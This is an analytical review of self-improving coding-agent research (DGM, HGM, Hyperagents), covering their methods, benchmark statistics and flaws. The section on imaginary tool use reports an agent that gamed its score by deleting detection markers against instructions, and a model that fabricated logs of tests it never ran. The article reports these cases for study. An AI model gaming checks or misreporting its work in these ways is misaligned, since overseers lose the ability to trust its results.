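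In April 2025 Maxime Robeyns, Martin Szummer and Laurence Aitchison published *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*. A coding agent is a program that uses a foundation model and tools to read, write and run code, so it has the skills to work on its own source code. The paper's agent can edit its prompts, its tools and the way it organises its work. The benchmarks, the formula that combines test results with cost and running time, and the outer loop that runs the tests are fixed. On a random subset of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real faults in published software, the agent's score rose from 17% to 53%.

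That is a large gain with an unchanged underlying model, although the initial agent was very basic and had much room to improve. The figure is also somewhat inflated, because the same benchmark helped to select the best version, and the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. In each round, the best agent so far writes the next version, so later versions are unlikely to build on a change that lowers the score at first, even if it would have made a larger improvement possible later.

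## The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) keeps an archive of every agent version that still works, and any of them may produce the next, whereas Robeyns's system always builds on the best agent so far. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) present it as an attempt to build Schmidhuber's Gödel machine with experiments in place of proofs. The team, from the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the company Sakana AI, posted the paper in May 2025 and published it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

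### Why the DGM does without proofs

An extra tool, such as one that runs tests, may or may not improve a coding agent's performance, depending on the task and on how the underlying model was trained. Zhang and colleagues point out that a testing tool designed for one set-up may confuse the agent in another. They conclude that, without restrictive assumptions, nobody can prove in practice that such a change will help.

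A Gödel machine would need axioms from which it could prove how the model will respond to the new tool. Such a proof would have to cover the model's weights, which the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents can't read because they use commercial models over the internet.

In one example from the experiments, nobody could have predicted from the suggestion alone how well the resulting tool would work. Two agents received the same suggestion, to write a tool that edits part of a file instead of overwriting all of it. One wrote a tool that replaces an exact piece of text, provided the text occurs only once in the file. The other wrote a tool that edits by line or by token (a short chunk of text). Zhang and colleagues report that different versions of the same feature can perform very differently, and many later agents built on the first version.

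### How the loop works

The scores come from two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 reported bugs from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent gets the project's code and the bug report, and must change the code so that hidden tests pass. Some of these tests fail until the bug is fixed, and others check that everything else still works. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, 93 software developers helped vet the tasks. The second benchmark, Polyglot, has 225 smaller exercises in six programming languages.

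A run starts with one simple agent that has two tools. One runs commands, and the other views or overwrites whole files. Each iteration then produces one new agent:

1. The DGM picks a parent from the archive at random, favouring agents with high scores and few children.
2. OpenAI's model o1 reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as if it were a fault report.
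3. The parent edits a copy of its own code to carry out the proposal. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), a model from October 2024, powers the parent during this step.
4. The DGM tests the resulting child. On SWE-bench, the child first attempts 10 tasks, which check whether it can still edit code at all. If it can, it attempts 50 more. If it solves over 40% of these 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive, it attempts another 140, for a total of 200.
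5. Every child that can still edit code enters the archive, whatever its score. The DGM discards the others.

An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its weight

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) · 1/(1 + n),

where α is its score as a fraction and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. Agents with a perfect score are excluded. The first factor rises with the score, and the second shrinks with every working child.

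Suppose the archive contains the initial agent, with a score of 20%, and a newer one with 50%, and neither has children. Their weights are 0.047 and 0.5, so the DGM picks the newer agent about ten times as often, although its score is only 2.5 times as high. Selection in this range is therefore much steeper than "roughly proportional" to performance, which is how Zhang and colleagues describe it. Once the newer agent has nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05 and the two are about equally likely to be picked.

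Every agent keeps a nonzero weight, so the search can always return to a lineage that looks unpromising. In the main run on SWE-bench, two of the best agent's ancestors, from iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their own parents.

A child doesn't have to outscore its parent to enter the archive. Scores influence only how often an agent becomes a parent and how thoroughly the DGM tests it. When a Gödel machine switches to a new program, that program controls everything the machine does afterwards, so the switch needs strong justification. In the DGM, a bad rewrite wastes one iteration, because the loop lies outside the code that the agents can edit. As in other systems that rely on tests, the Löbian obstacle does not arise.

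### What the agents cannot change

The agents can rewrite their prompts, their tools and the way they organise their work. They cannot change the models' weights, the benchmarks, or the rules for selecting parents and maintaining the archive. Zhang and colleagues kept the selection procedure fixed because, they write, evolving it too could take exponentially more computation for the same improvements.

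The diagnosis procedure in step 2 is also fixed. The paper's main text describes each parent as analysing its own logs, but according to the appendix, a separate model does this with a prompt that never changes. The prompt also contains a good deal of human experience, such as advice to avoid loops without an exit condition, which can leave an agent stuck, and tools that only work for one project.

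The DGM is self-referential in a narrower sense than a Gödel machine. The agent improves its ability to implement proposed changes, but a fixed model proposes them and a fixed procedure selects which agent modifies itself next.

### From 20% to 50%

After 80 iterations on SWE-bench, the best agent solved 50.0% of the 200 tasks, compared with 20.0% for the initial agent. On Polyglot, where the agents used OpenAI's o3-mini, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 exercises used during the run and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark.

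The changes behind the SWE-bench result are ordinary software engineering. The best agent can view a range of lines in a file and replace a single piece of text. It summarises its earlier conversation when that becomes too long for the model, and it rejects solutions that are empty or change only test files. It makes up to three attempts at each task, and later attempts can draw on the results of earlier ones. It compares the attempts by running the project's existing tests on each, and uses a model to break ties.

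Hand-built agents already had many such features. OpenHands solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks with the same version of Claude. It was the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's organisers had reproduced by April 2025. The DGM therefore turned a deliberately simple agent into one about as good as those designed by people. On Polyglot, its best agent clearly beat Aider, a coding agent that people had been developing and testing against that benchmark for over a year. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that closed-source agents still did better on SWE-bench.

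Some of the gain also comes from extra computation on each task. The initial agent makes one attempt, while the best agent makes up to three. No experiment gave the initial agent three attempts with a simple rule for choosing among them. Zhang and colleagues report that better agents cost more to run, though some expensive ones performed worse than cheaper ones.

A run on SWE-bench takes about two weeks and costs an estimated $22,000. Most of that seems to pay for testing. Of the 80 children, 41 could still edit code, and testing each one on 60 tasks costs about $350, for a total of roughly $14,000 before any of them moves on to the larger set. Testing on Polyglot is much cheaper, at about $5 for 60 exercises with o3-mini.

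### Removing one part at a time

To find out which parts of the system matter, Zhang and colleagues ran three weaker versions of it, each also for 80 iterations. In one, the initial agent makes all the modifications, so later agents never use their improved skills to modify themselves. Another has no archive and always modifies the latest working agent. The third, DGM Greedy, always picks the highest-scoring agent to modify, as Robeyns's system does.

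| Version | SWE-bench (best agent) | Polyglot, 50 exercises (best agent) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Initial agent makes all modifications | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| DGM Greedy | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The table's clearest result is that the system hardly improves without an archive, because one bad modification harms every later version.

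The result for self-improvement is more modest. When the initial agent makes all the modifications, the score still rises by 19 points on SWE-bench and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 30 and 24 for the full system. Most of the progress therefore came from a fixed agent rewriting other agents, with tests and an archive to select among them. Self-improvement in the strict sense added the remaining 11 points on SWE-bench and 10 on Polyglot.

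The comparison also isn't at equal cost. The version without self-improvement and the version without an archive each cost about $10,000 on SWE-bench, less than half as much as the full DGM. A likely reason is that they produced fewer working children to test, 32.5% of the total compared with 51.3%. Zhang and colleagues argue that spending more on a system that has stopped improving would be pointless. This argument is convincing for the version without an archive, but the version without self-improvement had gained 19 points and could have run for about twice as long on the full DGM's budget.

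### Sampling error and the best of 80

The gain from 20% to 50% is very unlikely to be due to sampling error. If the tasks are treated as a random sample, the score of an agent that solves a fraction p of n tasks has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). On 200 tasks, this is 2.8 percentage points for a score of 20% and 3.5 points for a score of 50%, which gives the latter a 95% interval of about 43% to 57%. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of their difference is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors, or about 4.5 points. The 30-point gain is more than six times as large.

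The comparisons between versions of the system are less certain. On SWE-bench, the 11-point advantage over the version with a fixed modifier is a little over two standard errors. On Polyglot, the 10-point advantage is 19 exercises solved instead of 14, barely more than one standard error. These calculations treat the two scores as independent, but both agents attempted the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison would usually be more precise.

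They also leave out chance variation between runs. One lucky early modification can benefit dozens of descendants, so a second run might give quite a different result. Zhang and colleagues ran the full DGM three times on Polyglot and got a mean score of 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Those figures fit runs whose best agents solved 19, 21 and 21 of the 50 exercises. The small spread is reassuring about the full system, but they report no repeated runs for the weaker versions or for SWE-bench.

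The reported score is also biased upwards, like that of Robeyns's agent, because it is the highest of many. If all 80 agents had a true score of 50% and took the 200-task test, the best result would average about 58.6%, or 8.6 points too high. The actual bias must be smaller, since few agents reached the full test. If ten had taken it, the bias would be about 5.4 points. Subtracting the full 8.6 points still leaves a gain of more than 21 points.

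Polyglot provides a direct check, because Zhang and colleagues later tested the initial and best agents on the full benchmark, where they solved 32 and 69 of 225 exercises. If both agents got the same results as before on the 50 exercises used during the run, they solved 25 and 50 of the other 175. The success rate on those 175 would then have doubled, a gain of about 14 percentage points, compared with 24 on the 50 exercises that guided the search. Some of the gap may be chance, but selecting agents by their scores on the 50 exercises would produce a gap in this direction.

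SWE-bench has no similar check, and all the reported scores come from the 200 tasks. These are not a random sample. According to the list in the appendix, 153 come from the web framework Django, 25 from Sphinx, 22 from Astropy and none from the other nine projects. The subset seems about as hard as the full benchmark, since OpenHands scored 51.0% on it and 53.0% on all 500 tasks. But an agent tuned to Django's code might do worse on the missing projects.

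### Transfer to other models and benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the search had merely found tricks for particular tasks, in which case the improvements should disappear when the model or the benchmark changes. They gave the initial agent and the best agent from each run a different model, and they tried each best agent on the other benchmark. The standard errors in the table were calculated with the formula above.

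| Best agent from | Tested on | Model | Initial agent | Best agent | Gain (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench run | SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | 40.5 (4.4) |
| SWE-bench run | SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% | 10.0 (4.5) |
| SWE-bench run | Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2% | 28.9% | 14.7 (3.8) |
| Polyglot run | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 20.0% | 24.5% | 4.5 (4.2) |
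| Polyglot run | Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 32.0% | 33.3% | 1.3 (4.4) |
| Polyglot run | Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% | 1.2 (4.5) |

The agent from the SWE-bench run transfers well to another benchmark and another model. On Polyglot, which that run did not use, it does almost as well as the agent that the DGM developed on Polyglot itself. It also does better with Claude 3.7 Sonnet than with the model used in the search. The initial agent does no better with the newer model, which suggests that its crude tools limited both models.

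The agent from the Polyglot run raised the SWE-bench score from 40 to 49 tasks out of 200, but this gain is only about one standard error, so it could easily be noise. A task-by-task comparison might still show a real gain. The nine-task difference would be statistically significant if no more than about 21 tasks were solved by only one of the two agents, for example 15 by the new agent and 6 by the old one. But the models' answers vary between attempts, so even two copies of the same agent would differ on some tasks.

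With either version of Claude, the gains on Polyglot itself are about three exercises out of 225. A gain of 1.3 points with a standard error of 4.4 is no evidence that the improvements carry over to other models, although Zhang and colleagues take these results as a sign that they do. The run seems more likely to have found ways around the weaknesses of o3-mini. Replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raises the initial agent's score from 14.2% to 32.0%, which is slightly higher than the score reached after 80 iterations of rewriting.

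Transfer between programming languages worked better. In another experiment, the DGM used only Python exercises from Polyglot during the search. The resulting agent did about as well on the other languages as an agent developed on all the languages.

### A perfect score without a repair

Zhang and colleagues also used the DGM on a fault in its own agents. When a conversation became very long, Claude sometimes stopped using its tools and made up commands and their results. In one case it wrote a log of six passing tests it had not run. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* adds that such a log then became part of the agent's context, so the agent later believed its changes had been properly tested.

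The experiment scored each agent from 0 to 2 on how well it avoided imaginary tool use on three SWE-bench tasks. The scoring program detected imaginary tool use from markers that the agent's code recorded whenever it really used a tool. Over 150 iterations, one agent reached 1.67 with real improvements. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, without solving the problem, by removing the markers against explicit instructions so that the scoring program could no longer detect imaginary tool use.

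Zhang and colleagues call this objective hacking. They had hidden the scoring program from the agents, and found that such cases were more frequent when it was visible. They discovered the trick by reading the code changes, which the archive records for every agent. That was feasible for a short change in a small program, but they warn that repeated self-modification could make the code too complex for people to follow.

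A proof requirement would not have prevented this. The rewrite raised the score, so a Gödel machine with that score as its utility function could in principle have proved the rewrite worthwhile, just as it might prove that it should take control of its own reward device.

The main experiments carried a similar risk, because o1 receives the hidden tests for the failed task when it proposes an improvement and could in principle pass on the answers for the agent to build into its code. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and modifications by hand and found no sign of this. The SWE-bench agent's successful transfer to Polyglot is further evidence against it. They ran all agents in isolated environments with time limits and restricted network access, and report no harmful behaviour.

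### SWE-bench Verified in 2026

SWE-bench Verified turned out to be a poorer standard than it had seemed in 2025. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%), about a sixth of the whole benchmark. In 49 cases the tests required details that the task description didn't mention, such as the name of a new function. In 26 they checked for features that nobody had asked for.

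The audit also found that models had seen some of the tasks in training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the official solution or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the preceding six months, compared with 50% for the DGM's agent. OpenAI argued that such gains increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark, stopped reporting scores on it and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro. Epoch AI, which runs its own tests of models, now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed".

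All four tasks that OpenAI uses to illustrate memorised knowledge are among the DGM's 200. The models in those examples are newer than the ones the DGM used, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the DGM used, may also have been trained on some of the tasks. Memorised solutions cannot explain the gain by themselves, however, because the initial and final agents used the same model weights. At most, better tools may have helped the final agent use what the model had memorised.

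The flawed tests may have done more harm to the search. The DGM uses failed tasks to choose its improvements, and OpenAI found the flaws among tasks that a strong model often fails. The tests for one of these tasks, a Django task in the DGM's set, require a parameter that the description doesn't explicitly ask for, so an agent could fix the reported fault and still fail. The diagnosing model would then look for a weakness that the agent doesn't have, and the next modification might be wasted.

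Code can also pass the tests without being good. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of three of the benchmark's projects review changes written by agents. The maintainers would have rejected many of the changes that passed the tests. One of the three projects is Sphinx, which supplies 25 of the DGM's tasks.

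In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the scaffold, test environments and text-length limits in its own evaluation and re-tested key models. Their scores rose significantly although the models themselves had not changed. This supports the idea behind the DGM, that the software around a model can still make a large difference to what it achieves.

### Does a better coder make a better self-improver?

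Zhang and colleagues state that the DGM depends on the assumption that an agent with a higher coding score is also better at improving itself. They argue that changing one's own code is a coding task. If the assumption is true, the coding benchmark also measures progress in self-improvement; otherwise, the DGM may be selecting parents that solve tasks well but produce poor children.

The best evidence for the assumption is that 41 of 80 children in the full DGM could still edit code, compared with 26 of 80 when the initial agent made all the modifications. This difference of about 2.5 standard errors suggests that the later agents were more reliable at modifying code, although keeping the ability to edit code is a weak test of self-improvement.

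But finding a worthwhile change is at least as important as implementing it, and in the Darwin Gödel Machine, o1 finds the changes. Each SWE-bench task comes with a description of what is wrong, so the benchmark doesn't measure abilities that an agent might need to diagnose itself. The argument that self-improvement is a coding task therefore applies only to implementing changes.

The assumption looks weakest for the Polyglot run, in which o3-mini solved the exercises but Claude 3.5 Sonnet powered the agents when they modified themselves. With Claude, the run's best agent scored 33.3% and the initial agent 32.0%. So by the DGM's own measure, the evolved agent was hardly a better coder than the initial one when it worked on its own code, even though its score with o3-mini had more than doubled.

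The rule for choosing parents doesn't correct for such a mismatch. An agent's weight falls with each working child, but children that can no longer edit code don't count. Suppose two agents both score 40% and each has produced six children. If all of the first agent's children work and all of the second's are broken, the first agent's weight is divided by seven while the second's is unchanged, so the DGM is seven times as likely to pick the second. The rule is meant to direct the search to less explored branches, but it also favors agents that are bad at modifying themselves.

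A more direct test would measure how well an agent's descendants perform. A later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, takes this approach.

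## The Huxley-Gödel Machine and Hyperagents

The DGM chooses parents mainly by their coding scores, although a good coder may have poor descendants. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), which Schmidhuber and colleagues built at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology, ranks agents by how well their descendants perform. The DGM also relies on procedures that its agents can't change, such as those for diagnosing failures and picking parents. Hyperagents, from a team led by the DGM's first author, Jenny Zhang, can rewrite the procedure that modifies them, but they can't change the rule for picking parents, except in one preliminary experiment.

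### Good scores and good descendants

In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) ran the HGM, the DGM and Robeyns's Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) to test whether high-scoring agents have good descendants. For every agent in the resulting trees, they recorded the highest score among its descendants, then calculated how strongly this score correlates with the measure each method uses to choose parents.

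| Method | Measure for choosing parents | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | agent's own score | 0.444 (0.444) | 0.274 (0.274) |
| DGM | agent's own score | 0.285 (0.406) | 0.383 (0.357) |
| HGM | pooled score of agent and descendants | 0.778 (0.512) | 0.626 (0.873) |

The main figures give more weight to agents with more tests behind their predictions, and the figures in brackets weight all agents equally. A correlation of 0.285 means an agent's score accounts for only about 8% of the variance in its best descendant's score.

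Some of this mismatch may be noise. On 60 tasks, a score of 50% has a standard error of 6.5 points, about half the gap between the initial agent's 40% and the DGM's best score in these experiments. Errors of that size would weaken the measured correlation even if better coders always had better descendants.

The HGM's higher correlations are also hard to interpret. To avoid circularity, Wang and colleagues left out the agent itself and the branch containing its best descendant when calculating the HGM's prediction. But the prediction still uses the results of other descendants, whereas an agent's own score is available before it has any descendants. The HGM also gives more children to agents with high pooled scores, and an agent with more children has more chances to produce a very good one. On SWE-bench, the unweighted correlation is only slightly higher than SICA's.

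### Clade metaproductivity

In biology, a clade is an ancestor together with all its descendants. The biologist Julian Huxley's use of the idea gave the HGM its name. Wang and colleagues define the clade metaproductivity (CMP) of an agent a as the expected performance of the agent that the search would finally select from a's clade:

CMP_π(T, a) = E[ U( argmax_{a′ ∈ C(T_B, a)} Score_π(a′) ) ].

Here T is the current tree of agents, π is the policy the search follows from now on, and T_B is the tree when the budget runs out. C(T_B, a) is a's clade in that final tree, Score_π is the measure used to select the final agent, and U is the fraction of tasks an agent solves. If selection always finds the best agent, CMP is the expected maximum of U in the clade. A mediocre agent can therefore have a high CMP if its descendants keep improving.

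Nobody can calculate this number during a search, because it depends on agents that do not exist yet. The HGM estimates it by pooling all test results in the clade so far:

estimated CMP(a) = successes in a's clade / (successes + failures in a's clade).

This estimate is an average, whereas CMP concerns the best agent. Suppose three agents in a clade each solve 1 of 10 tasks and a fourth solves 9 of 10. The pooled rate is 12 out of 40, or 30%, so a clade of four agents that each solve half their tasks would rank higher. The HGM reduces this problem by testing promising agents more often. If the fourth agent is tested on 40 tasks in total and solves 36, the pooled rate rises to 39 out of 70, or 56%.

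For an agent without descendants, the estimate is its own score. The HGM therefore relies on the same assumption about new agents as the DGM, and drops it only as their descendants' results come in.

### How the HGM chooses

The DGM tests each new agent on a batch of tasks straight away. The HGM instead decides at each step whether to create another agent or test an existing one on a single task. It creates one if N^0.6 is at least the number of agents in the tree, where N is the number of tests so far. After 800 tests it has about 55 agents, tested about 15 times each on average. If every agent took 60 tests, as in the first two stages of the DGM's testing, 800 tests would cover only 13 agents.

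The HGM picks agents by Thompson sampling, a standard method for choosing between options with uncertain value. For each agent it draws a random number from the distribution

Beta(τ(1 + successes), τ(1 + failures)),

and the agent with the highest number wins. To pick a parent, the HGM uses the successes and failures of the whole clade. To pick an agent to test, it uses only that agent's own results. Agents with few results have widely scattered draws, so they still win sometimes. The factor τ is the total budget divided by what remains of it. It starts at 1 and reaches 10 when a tenth of the budget is left, which concentrates the draws around the observed success rates.

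In the following example, the lower-scoring parent is the better choice:

| Agent | Own tests | Its two children | Whole clade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 and 2 of 10 | 11 of 30 (37%) |
| B | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | 17 of 30 (57%) |

A is the better coder, but its children solved 25% of their tasks, while B's solved 65%. If the next child resembles its siblings, B should be the parent. Both agents have two working children, so the DGM's rule is about 2.7 times as likely to choose A as B. Under the HGM's rule, early in a run, the number drawn for B is higher than the number drawn for A about 94% of the time. The children can also become parents, and under both rules B's better child is the most likely choice.

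When the budget runs out, the HGM returns the agent with the highest low estimate of ability, which is the first percentile of the distribution that the agent's test results imply. An agent that solved 3 of 3 tasks gets about 32% on this measure, and one that solved 30 of 50 gets about 44%, so the HGM returns the second despite its lower success rate.

### What the theorem assumes

Wang and colleagues prove that access to true CMP values is enough to implement a Gödel machine in a restricted setting. Their main text lists four assumptions, and the appendix adds that the axioms are complete and the budget is known. The full list is:

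- Only the final agent's performance counts, and the machine receives no reward before the end.
- Tests are repeatable, so an agent's expected result on a task does not depend on when it takes the test or what happened before.
- The machine's axioms are complete and include full knowledge of the utility function.
- The computing budget is finite and known.
- Searching for proofs uses none of the budget.
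- Each self-modification uses exactly one unit of it.

The formal model also restricts the machine's choices. At each step, the machine receives a parent, its newest child and the remaining budget, and either makes the child the next parent or keeps the current one. It can't return to an agent it has discarded. The final agent must be the last parent or the last child, and ties go to the parent.

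The proof is short. If the machine accepts the child, every later agent descends from that child, so the final agent belongs to the child's clade. The child's CMP is therefore the expected performance of the final agent if the machine accepts, and the parent's CMP is the expected performance if it rejects. A Gödel machine would accept the child if it could prove that accepting has the higher value, and anyone who knows both values can make the same decision without a proof.

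In effect, the theorem restates what CMP means in this setting, since CMP is the quantity the Gödel machine has to compare. The theorem assumes that the machine already knows which value is higher, which is the hard part to find out. It also leaves out the time needed to find proofs and the fact that the machine has only one life, both of which Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem takes into account. The values must also be correct for the Gödel machine's own future policy, because the same clade may have a different value under another search method.

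The guarantee no longer holds once the HGM replaces the true values with estimates. Wang and colleagues prove no limit on the estimation error, and even a small error can reverse a decision. Separating success rates of 50% and 52% by two standard errors would take about 5,000 tests per clade, but their main comparison allowed 800 for the entire run. More tests would not remove the error, because the estimate averages the descendants so far, whereas CMP depends on the best one still to come. The HGM also works outside the theorem's setting, since it can return to any agent in the tree. The theorem explains why CMP is a sensible target, but evidence for the HGM itself has to come from experiments.

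### Results against the DGM and SICA

Each of the three methods started from the same agent and was allowed 800 tests. On SWE-bench, GPT-5 wrote the modifications and GPT-5 mini attempted the tasks. On Polyglot, a large version of Qwen3-Coder, an openly available model, wrote the modifications and a small version attempted the tasks.

| Method | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
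|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The HGM's lead over the DGM is small. On SWE-bench, the HGM solved 34 tasks and the DGM solved 32. On Polyglot, their percentages are consistent with 18 and 16 solved exercises out of 59. With so few tasks, the standard error of each difference is more than eight percentage points, so neither lead is evidence that the HGM finds better agents. Wang and colleagues don't report how much the results vary across repeated runs.

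The saving in computing time is much larger, at a factor of 2.4 on SWE-bench and 6.9 on Polyglot. But all three methods were given the same number of tests, and the HGM ran asynchronously, starting a new step on each processor as soon as the previous one finished, which other methods could also do. Since the HGM also differs from the DGM in how it chooses parents and distributes tests, the comparison can't isolate the benefit of the clade estimate.

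SICA's 50% on SWE-bench also calls for caution because the run used less than half its budget. After 360 tests, SICA's prompts repeatedly exceeded the model's maximum length.

### What "human-level" means

In the paper's title, "human-level" refers to the design of coding agents, not to human programmers. Wang and colleagues ran the HGM for 8,000 evaluations on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, where OpenAI later found many flawed tests. With GPT-5 mini, the agent's score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%, higher than any human-designed agent using that model on the public leaderboard. The gain of 41 tasks is about 2.6 standard errors, though it was measured on the same tasks used in the search.

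They then tested the best agent on SWE-bench Lite, a related set of 300 tasks, and compared it with the human-designed SWE-agent. The HGM's agent scored 57.3% with GPT-5. SWE-agent's score of 56.7% with Claude 4 Sonnet was the best officially checked result as of September 2025. The difference is two tasks, and the agents used different models.

A fairer comparison uses GPT-5 mini for both agents and leaves out the 93 tasks that also appear in SWE-bench Verified. On the other 207, the HGM's agent solved 83 and SWE-agent solved 82. The HGM's initial agent solved 72, so the search gained 11 tasks, a little over one standard error. These results support the claim that the HGM matched a leading human design on this benchmark. However, the initial agent was already close, and much of its performance came from the model.

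### More evidence for each modification

The HGM improves the choice of parent, but each modification still responds to a single failed attempt at one task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) keeps the HGM's selection rule but gives the parent more information, which may be its own attempts at two different tasks or another lineage's attempt at a task the parent failed. The archive already contains these records, so the comparisons need no extra tests.

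Suppose a task requires five features of an agent's code, and the agent fails because one is missing. Given only this failure, a random guess at the missing feature has a one-in-five chance of being right. If the agent fails another task because it lacks the same feature, and the two tasks share only two required features, the chance rises to one in two. Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this argument. Their proof assumes that comparing failures is informative, but comparing two failures with different causes could mislead the agent. Their simulations set the size of the advantage from comparison by hand, so they show what would follow from that advantage but not that real agents have it.

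The reported gain is far larger than the HGM's. With the openly available model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the Polyglot score rises from 50.8% to 93.3% without any change to the model's weights. The same agent code scores 96.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If these figures hold up, rewriting an agent's code can achieve far more than the small gains of earlier systems. However, 50.8% does not correspond to a whole number of Polyglot's 225 exercises. It may come from a smaller set, in which case the before-and-after comparison is not exact.

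### Making the modifier editable

The DGM's fixed diagnosis prompt is about coding, so it is little help on other tasks. The assumption that a better agent is also better at modifying itself is even less plausible outside coding. An agent could become excellent at writing poetry without getting any better at changing its own code.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, therefore combine two agents into one editable program, called a hyperagent. The task agent performs the tasks, and the meta agent modifies the program, including its own code. The initial meta agent has a tool for running commands, another for editing files, and an instruction that amounts to "modify any part of the codebase". It can read earlier agents' test results and knows how many iterations remain. It has to work out everything else about how to improve. The rest of the loop, including the archive and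 a fixed rule for picking parents, is essentially the DGM's.

Over time, some meta agents built their own research tools. One wrote a program that tracks scores across generations and calculates whether they are rising. Another kept notes on what had worked. When a paper-reviewing agent began accepting 94% of papers and its accuracy fell to 52%, the notes listed overcorrection in the previous change as the cause and explicit grounds for rejection as a proposed fix.

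### Tasks, gains and controls

Zhang and colleagues tested hyperagents on four kinds of task and ran each method five times. The numbers below are medians.

With the same models and number of iterations (80) as the DGM, the score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, compared with the DGM's 30.7%. The editable modifier gave no advantage in coding, but it worked without a diagnosis prompt written for coding.

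In a second experiment, the agents had to improve at two tasks at once during each run of 100 iterations. The tasks were predicting whether a machine-learning conference had accepted a paper and designing reward functions, the formulas that define what a simulated four-legged robot should learn. In the robot task, the agents practised on making the robot walk forward, and the final test was to make it raise its body as high as possible.

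| Method | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Meta agent fixed | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM with prompts rewritten by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The rise from 0 to 0.71 in paper review overstates how much the agent's reviewing improved. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the initial agent scored zero because its answers were not in the required format. Reviewing skill accounts for much less of the gain, since one agent that accepted 99% of papers judged 49% of them correctly. The zeros for the controls also suggest that most of those runs never learned to give valid answers. An editable meta agent evidently helped the system produce valid answers, but the table does not show how much it improved the reviewing.

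The robot results are more informative. The score rose from 0.060 to 0.213 with a fixed meta agent, and to 0.372 when the meta agent could also be edited. Hyperagents usually found rewards that made the robot jump, whereas rewarding height directly only made it stand tall, which scored 0.348.

Zhang and colleagues report that hyperagents did significantly better than the original DGM and both reduced versions. With five pairs of runs, their test can reach significance at the usual 5% level only if it is one-sided and hyperagents do better in all five pairs. The lead over the DGM with rewritten prompts is not significant. Hyperagents seem to replace adapting the prompts by hand, but have not clearly outperformed it.

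### Does the skill of improving transfer?

The strongest evidence comes from grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems, a task the hyperagents had not practised. Zhang and colleagues took one hyperagent from each of the five earlier runs, choosing those whose descendants had improved most within a few generations. They then froze the meta agent and gave it 50 attempts to produce a better grader.

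The transferred hyperagents raised the score by 0.63, compared with 0.0 for the initial one. Zhang and colleagues then transferred the meta agent and the task agent separately to find out which was responsible. The meta agent alone raised the score by 0.62, with all five runs between 0.55 and 0.66, while the task agent alone raised it by 0.10, with runs ranging from 0 to 0.56. The system had therefore learned things about making modifications that were useful on a new task.

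The format problem occurs here too, and it caused the initial grader to score zero. The transferred hyperagents also started at zero, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the change of task. The transferred skill mainly saved time at the start, and its advantage shrank with more iterations. When the meta agent could keep changing, the transferred hyperagents reached 0.64 after 200 iterations and the initial one reached 0.61, a difference well within the noise.

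Another experiment started from a competent human-written grader that already gave valid answers. Its accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 56.1% to 60.1%. Even this four-point gain may be slightly too high, because the full benchmark includes the problems used during the search.

Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, have since used the same design to write optimisation algorithms that learn from experience. They report better results than human-designed methods on three classes of problem. This suggests that the approach is useful in another field, but they did not repeat the transfer experiment.

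### What hyperagents cannot change

A hyperagent cannot change the language models, the tasks, the scoring or the number of iterations. In the main experiments, it also cannot change the rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues kept these parts fixed for safety, to keep runs comparable and to stop agents from tampering with their scores. An agent can still exploit weaknesses in the training tasks without changing the scoring program.

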